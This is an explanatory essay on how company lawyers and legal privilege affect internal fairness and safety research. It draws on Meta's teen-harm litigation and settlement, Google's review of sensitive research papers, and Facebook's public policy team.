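The lender that measured a ratio of 0.70 and kept its model had produced evidence against itself, and any company that tests its own systems runs the same risk. A company's lawyers work for the company, not its users, and part of their job is to limit what a lawsuit could cost. A fairness analyst who finds a problem wants to describe it plainly to whoever can fix it, but a lawyer may worry that a plaintiff could use that description in court.

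Yan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies may avoid testing for unfairness when the law doesn't require it, because a bad result could add to their liability.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose the job board thinks there is a one in five chance that its recommender unlawfully hides openings from women. If it does and the company never tests for the problem, the company has a 10 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost $20 million. Not testing therefore costs an average of $400,000 (0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million). A test costs $50,000 and a fix costs $1 million, so a company that tests and always fixes what it finds spends less, an average of $250,000 ($50,000 + 0.2 × $1 million).

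A company that finds the problem and doesn't fix it is much worse off, because a court can see that it knew. If its chance of losing rises to 40 percent and the damages to $30 million, its average cost is $2.45 million. The lawyer can't tell in advance whether the company will fix the problem, since a product manager usually decides. With these figures, which leave out the jobs that women never hear about, testing lowers the company's average cost only if the chance of a fix is above about 93 percent. A lawyer who has watched product teams repeatedly postpone fixes could honestly advise against the test.

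If no plaintiff could ever see the finding, ignoring it would cost the company no more in court than never having tested, and testing would be worth the money as long as the chance of a fix was above 25 percent. But secrecy also weakens the company's incentive to fix a problem it finds. Suppose the fix turns out to cost $3 million. If the finding could come out in court, the company would pay for the fix to avoid an average loss of $12 million. If the finding stayed secret, the average loss would be only $2 million, and the company might leave the recommender as it is.

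### What legal privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, it covers those made to seek legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer. The company has to prove that a document qualifies, and it can lose the protection by sharing the substance of the advice with an outsider.

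A routine fairness check in an A/B test would therefore be hard to keep secret. Engineers run it to choose between two versions of a feature, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. The company has a stronger claim to secrecy if its lawyers request a test to advise on whether the recommender breaks the law. This is a reason to run the most sensitive tests through the legal department and show the results to as few people as possible. That may exclude the engineer who could fix the recommender, just as some lenders keep test results from their model builders.

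Courts accept the secrecy because a client who can speak freely may admit to a bad plan, and the lawyer can then argue against it. The court's order quotes a remark attributed to the American lawyer Elihu Root that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". Under the crime-fraud exception, the protection ends if the client uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud or, in some courts, other serious misconduct. Meta has been fighting over this exception since 2025.

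### The dispute over Meta's safety research

In September 2025 the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on claims that Meta had buried research on child safety. Six current and former Meta researchers had made the claims and given Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, had worked at the company for more than six years, partly on virtual reality. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he told senators that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage, from planning the research to sharing the results.

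By this account, lawyers rejected whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. They delayed others until researchers changed them to collect less incriminating information. They ruled out certain analyses, told researchers how to word their reports, and decided who inside the company could read them. Sattizahn said lawyers had edited the results of almost every report he published after 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, made internal research public. Researchers who objected were told that following the lawyers' advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

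Meta denied much of this. In replies quoted by Sattizahn and Senator Marsha Blackburn, the company said that lawyers could not approve or reject research projects and never edited results, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. A spokesperson said the researchers' examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative".

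The 180 studies don't settle the matter. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had done many of them, and that the complaint was about what lawyers did to studies, not about a lack of them. The two sides also disputed evidence that a child under 13 had suffered sexual harm. Meta said that privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. Sattizahn said that the rules did not apply because the researchers had interviewed the child's mother, with her consent, and recorded nothing that could identify the child. Who is right depends on what the interview notes contained, and Sattizahn said that Meta erased those notes.

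### What the courts have ruled

Better evidence came from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. In four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had advised. They wrote these messages while the work was going on, and Meta did not dispute their accuracy. Meta had handed over the documents during the case and then demanded them back as privileged.

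Judge Yvonne Williams read the four documents privately. Two recounted advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were especially vulnerable because of their stage of development, since government investigators could use those parts. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. The fourth discussed a presentation on harmful content that the researchers planned for Meta's executives.

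Judge Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected two of the District's three arguments. One was that Meta had given up its privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. But she agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied, because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used legal advice to obscure its liability while it was already facing related lawsuits. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

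In January 2026, two California courts reviewed the same four documents and sided with Meta. One was the federal court handling a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media, and the other was a state court in Los Angeles. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal ruling. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, gives the fullest account of both courts' reasoning. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that a company may keep legal advice about the direction of future research secret, as long as it does not destroy or conceal evidence.

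Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's decision, and the court refused in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that she was right, and the disagreement between the courts remains.

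The California rulings don't settle what happens when lawyers persuade a fairness team not to begin a study, which is the most important point for such a team. A court can order a company to produce a study that exists. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge let Meta keep secret lawyers' messages about changing a slide deck but made it hand over the original deck, as the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported. Plaintiffs could see what had changed, but not why. If a study never begins, there is no original to produce, so a lawyer who wants to limit the company's risk does best by stepping in before anyone has collected any data, which is also when a fairness team can do the most good.

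### What the research cost Meta

The lawyers had reason to worry about internal research. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change its apps for teenagers, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The advocacy group EPIC noted that the states relied heavily on Meta's own internal research and communications.

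Other companies could conclude from this that they should do less research or let lawyers control it more closely. That seems to be what happened at Meta after Haugen's disclosures, if Sattizahn's account is right. Or they could conclude that they should act on the research, because a study that led to a fix might have helped Meta's defence. Which conclusion a company draws will depend partly on who is in charge of the studies. A lawyer can recommend less research or tighter legal control without anyone else's help, but acting on the findings requires a product team to give something up.

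Secrecy can also become a habit. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to look again at its privilege claims for 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to hats Instagram had made, embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand lawyers use to mark a document as privileged. The accusation came from Meta's opponents, and a joke on a hat is weak evidence. But staff who mark everything as privileged make it harder for colleagues to learn from those documents, whether or not a court later accepts the label.

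### Google's review of research papers

In 2020, Google introduced a review of research on "sensitive topics" that required scientists to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis or sorting people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

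Reuters reported that the list of sensitive topics included systems that recommend or personalise web content and bias in Google's own services. These topics cover most of what a fairness team at a platform company does. Shortly before a paper on recommendation technology was published, a senior manager reviewing it told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges.

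Google declined to comment, so the closest thing to its side of the story is an internal web page for research staff that the reporters, Dave and Dastin, quoted. According to the page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is a fair reason for a review, and Google had long checked papers for trade secrets. But legal and reputational problems need different remedies. Authors can remove private data from a paper without changing its finding, whereas if the finding itself would embarrass the company, the only complete remedy is to weaken it.

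A company could block a paper on bias in its search results from being published and still send the full version to its search engineers. But if reviewers get involved before the research begins, the engineers may not get the findings either.

### Rule-writers and government relations at Facebook

Facebook's staff had a similar argument about the public policy team, which handles relations with governments and politicians. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo written on leaving the company, Cunningham (2020) complained that the team had a say in how Facebook wrote and enforced its content rules and designed its ranking algorithms, and that it often blocked changes that could hurt powerful political figures. Cunningham wanted a firewall like the one between a newspaper's newsroom and its business side. The public policy team would still explain decisions to governments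 but would no longer help make them.

The memo collected similar complaints from colleagues. In June 2020 an engineering lead who worked on elections and civic life wrote that Facebook was forcing the rule-writers to apply the company's principles consistently while also predicting how governments would react. Another employee described changes to group recommendations that had been vetoed that July because certain political groups would have lost reach and might have accused Facebook of bias before the US election. A former chief security officer had also complained publicly that one department was responsible both for the rules and for "keeping governments happy".

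Facebook's defenders argued that the public policy team understood local politics, languages and regulation, which the rule-writers needed to know about. Cunningham replied that an independent team could get that knowledge by asking for advice. In one case cited in the memo, Facebook's head of public policy in India had opposed penalties for a politician accused of hate speech. Facebook had acknowledged that she raised the political fallout but said this wasn't the only factor.

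Some colleagues who commented on the memo disagreed with it. One thought that Facebook already removed too much speech and that more independent rule-writers would remove more. Another agreed with most of the criticism but feared that the remedy could "hasten our own demise" by provoking governments. Cunningham asked for evidence that doing the right thing was bad for a company's survival. Another commenter pointed out that Twitter already kept the two functions in separate reporting lines, so separating them was at least possible.

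The parallel with lawyers is imperfect, because a company may choose to put up with a politician's displeasure but can't choose to ignore a statute, and its lawyers have a professional duty to tell it so. The pressure works in a similar way in both cases, though. If the same person must judge whether something is harmful and whether saying so will cause trouble, the second judgement tends to affect the first, and nobody else sees the first on its own.

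### The case for putting lawyers in charge

One advantage of having lawyers lead the team is that product staff usually obey lawyers. An independent team without that authority can write an excellent report that leads to no changes.

Privilege may also lead a company to run tests it would otherwise refuse to run. In the job board example, secrecy lowered the chance of a fix needed to justify testing from 93 percent to 25 percent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues more broadly that companies will speak frankly with a lawyer only if they are sure the conversation will stay private. The Chamber speaks for businesses that get sued, but the argument would also apply to a company that sincerely wanted to obey the law.

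Lawyers can improve a report, too. The Chamber's brief describes how they watch for drafts that present one employee's guess as the company's conclusion, or that use words like "negligence" loosely. Suppose an analyst at the job board sees that only five women clicked on mechanic openings and writes, "Our recommender discriminates against women." A lawyer would be right to object, because the analyst knows that the system showed the openings to 5,000 men and 100 women but doesn't yet know why. A good edit would replace the accusation with those numbers, which an engineer would need to find the problem. The advice in two of the District's four documents, to remove the parts that showed what Meta knew, seems much closer to leaving the numbers out.

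Lawyers' authority depends on having a law to cite, so it would do little for people whose harmless posts are limited because of their dialect. Even when a law applies, executives can overrule the lawyers' advice, as they can at lenders.

It also matters which lawyers are in charge. Lawyers who help a company comply with a new rule need to know where its systems fail so that the problems can be fixed before a regulator asks about them. But lawyers who defend the company in court would often prefer that nobody had written those problems down. Meta's lawyers gave the advice in the four documents after lawsuits had begun. In 2021 Microsoft at least kept these two jobs in separate groups, though Brad Smith was in charge of both.

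### Would a separate team have protected the findings?

Sattizahn at Meta and the scientists at Google worked outside their companies' legal departments, he on a virtual-reality team and they in a research organisation. Lawyers could still influence their work because the companies required legal review at several stages. Lawyers could influence even a fairness team with its own manager and budget if it needed their approval to begin a study or send out a report.

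The company could instead limit the lawyers' review. Lawyers might check a study for privacy and accurate wording, and give their views on legal risk in a separate note, but they could not cancel the study or change its numbers. The fairness team could then send its findings straight to the people who run the product. Some findings would end up in court, and the company would have to accept that in order to know about its own mistakes. Few general counsels would willingly recommend this, so someone above them would have to decide.

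Whoever a separate ethics team reports to may have the same interests as the lawyers. Cunningham noted that senior executives, sometimes including Mark Zuckerberg, routinely made the final decisions about prominent posts. A firewall between two teams would not have changed who made them. Twitter had separate reporting lines and a fairness team with access to top managers, but neither protected the team from a new owner.

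Separation can still affect what the executive sees. When one manager is responsible for both finding harm and avoiding trouble, that manager settles the conflict privately and sends up a single recommendation. The former security chief whom Cunningham quoted wanted a different vice president to speak for each side, so that the chief executive would hear both cases and have to choose between them. This benefit is modest, and it disappears if lawyers can keep the case about harm from reaching the executive. The fourth document in the Washington lawsuit is so troubling because the people waiting for that presentation were the ones who could have acted on it.

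Meta's 2026 settlement partly removes the problem from its executives' control. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the states and Meta will agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises about teenagers, not whether its algorithms are biased, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Black and colleagues describe the same trade-off in fair lending examinations, where secrecy helps companies and regulators speak openly but prevents everyone else from judging the results. Unlike legal privilege, this kind of confidentiality still lets someone outside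 the company read unfavorable findings.
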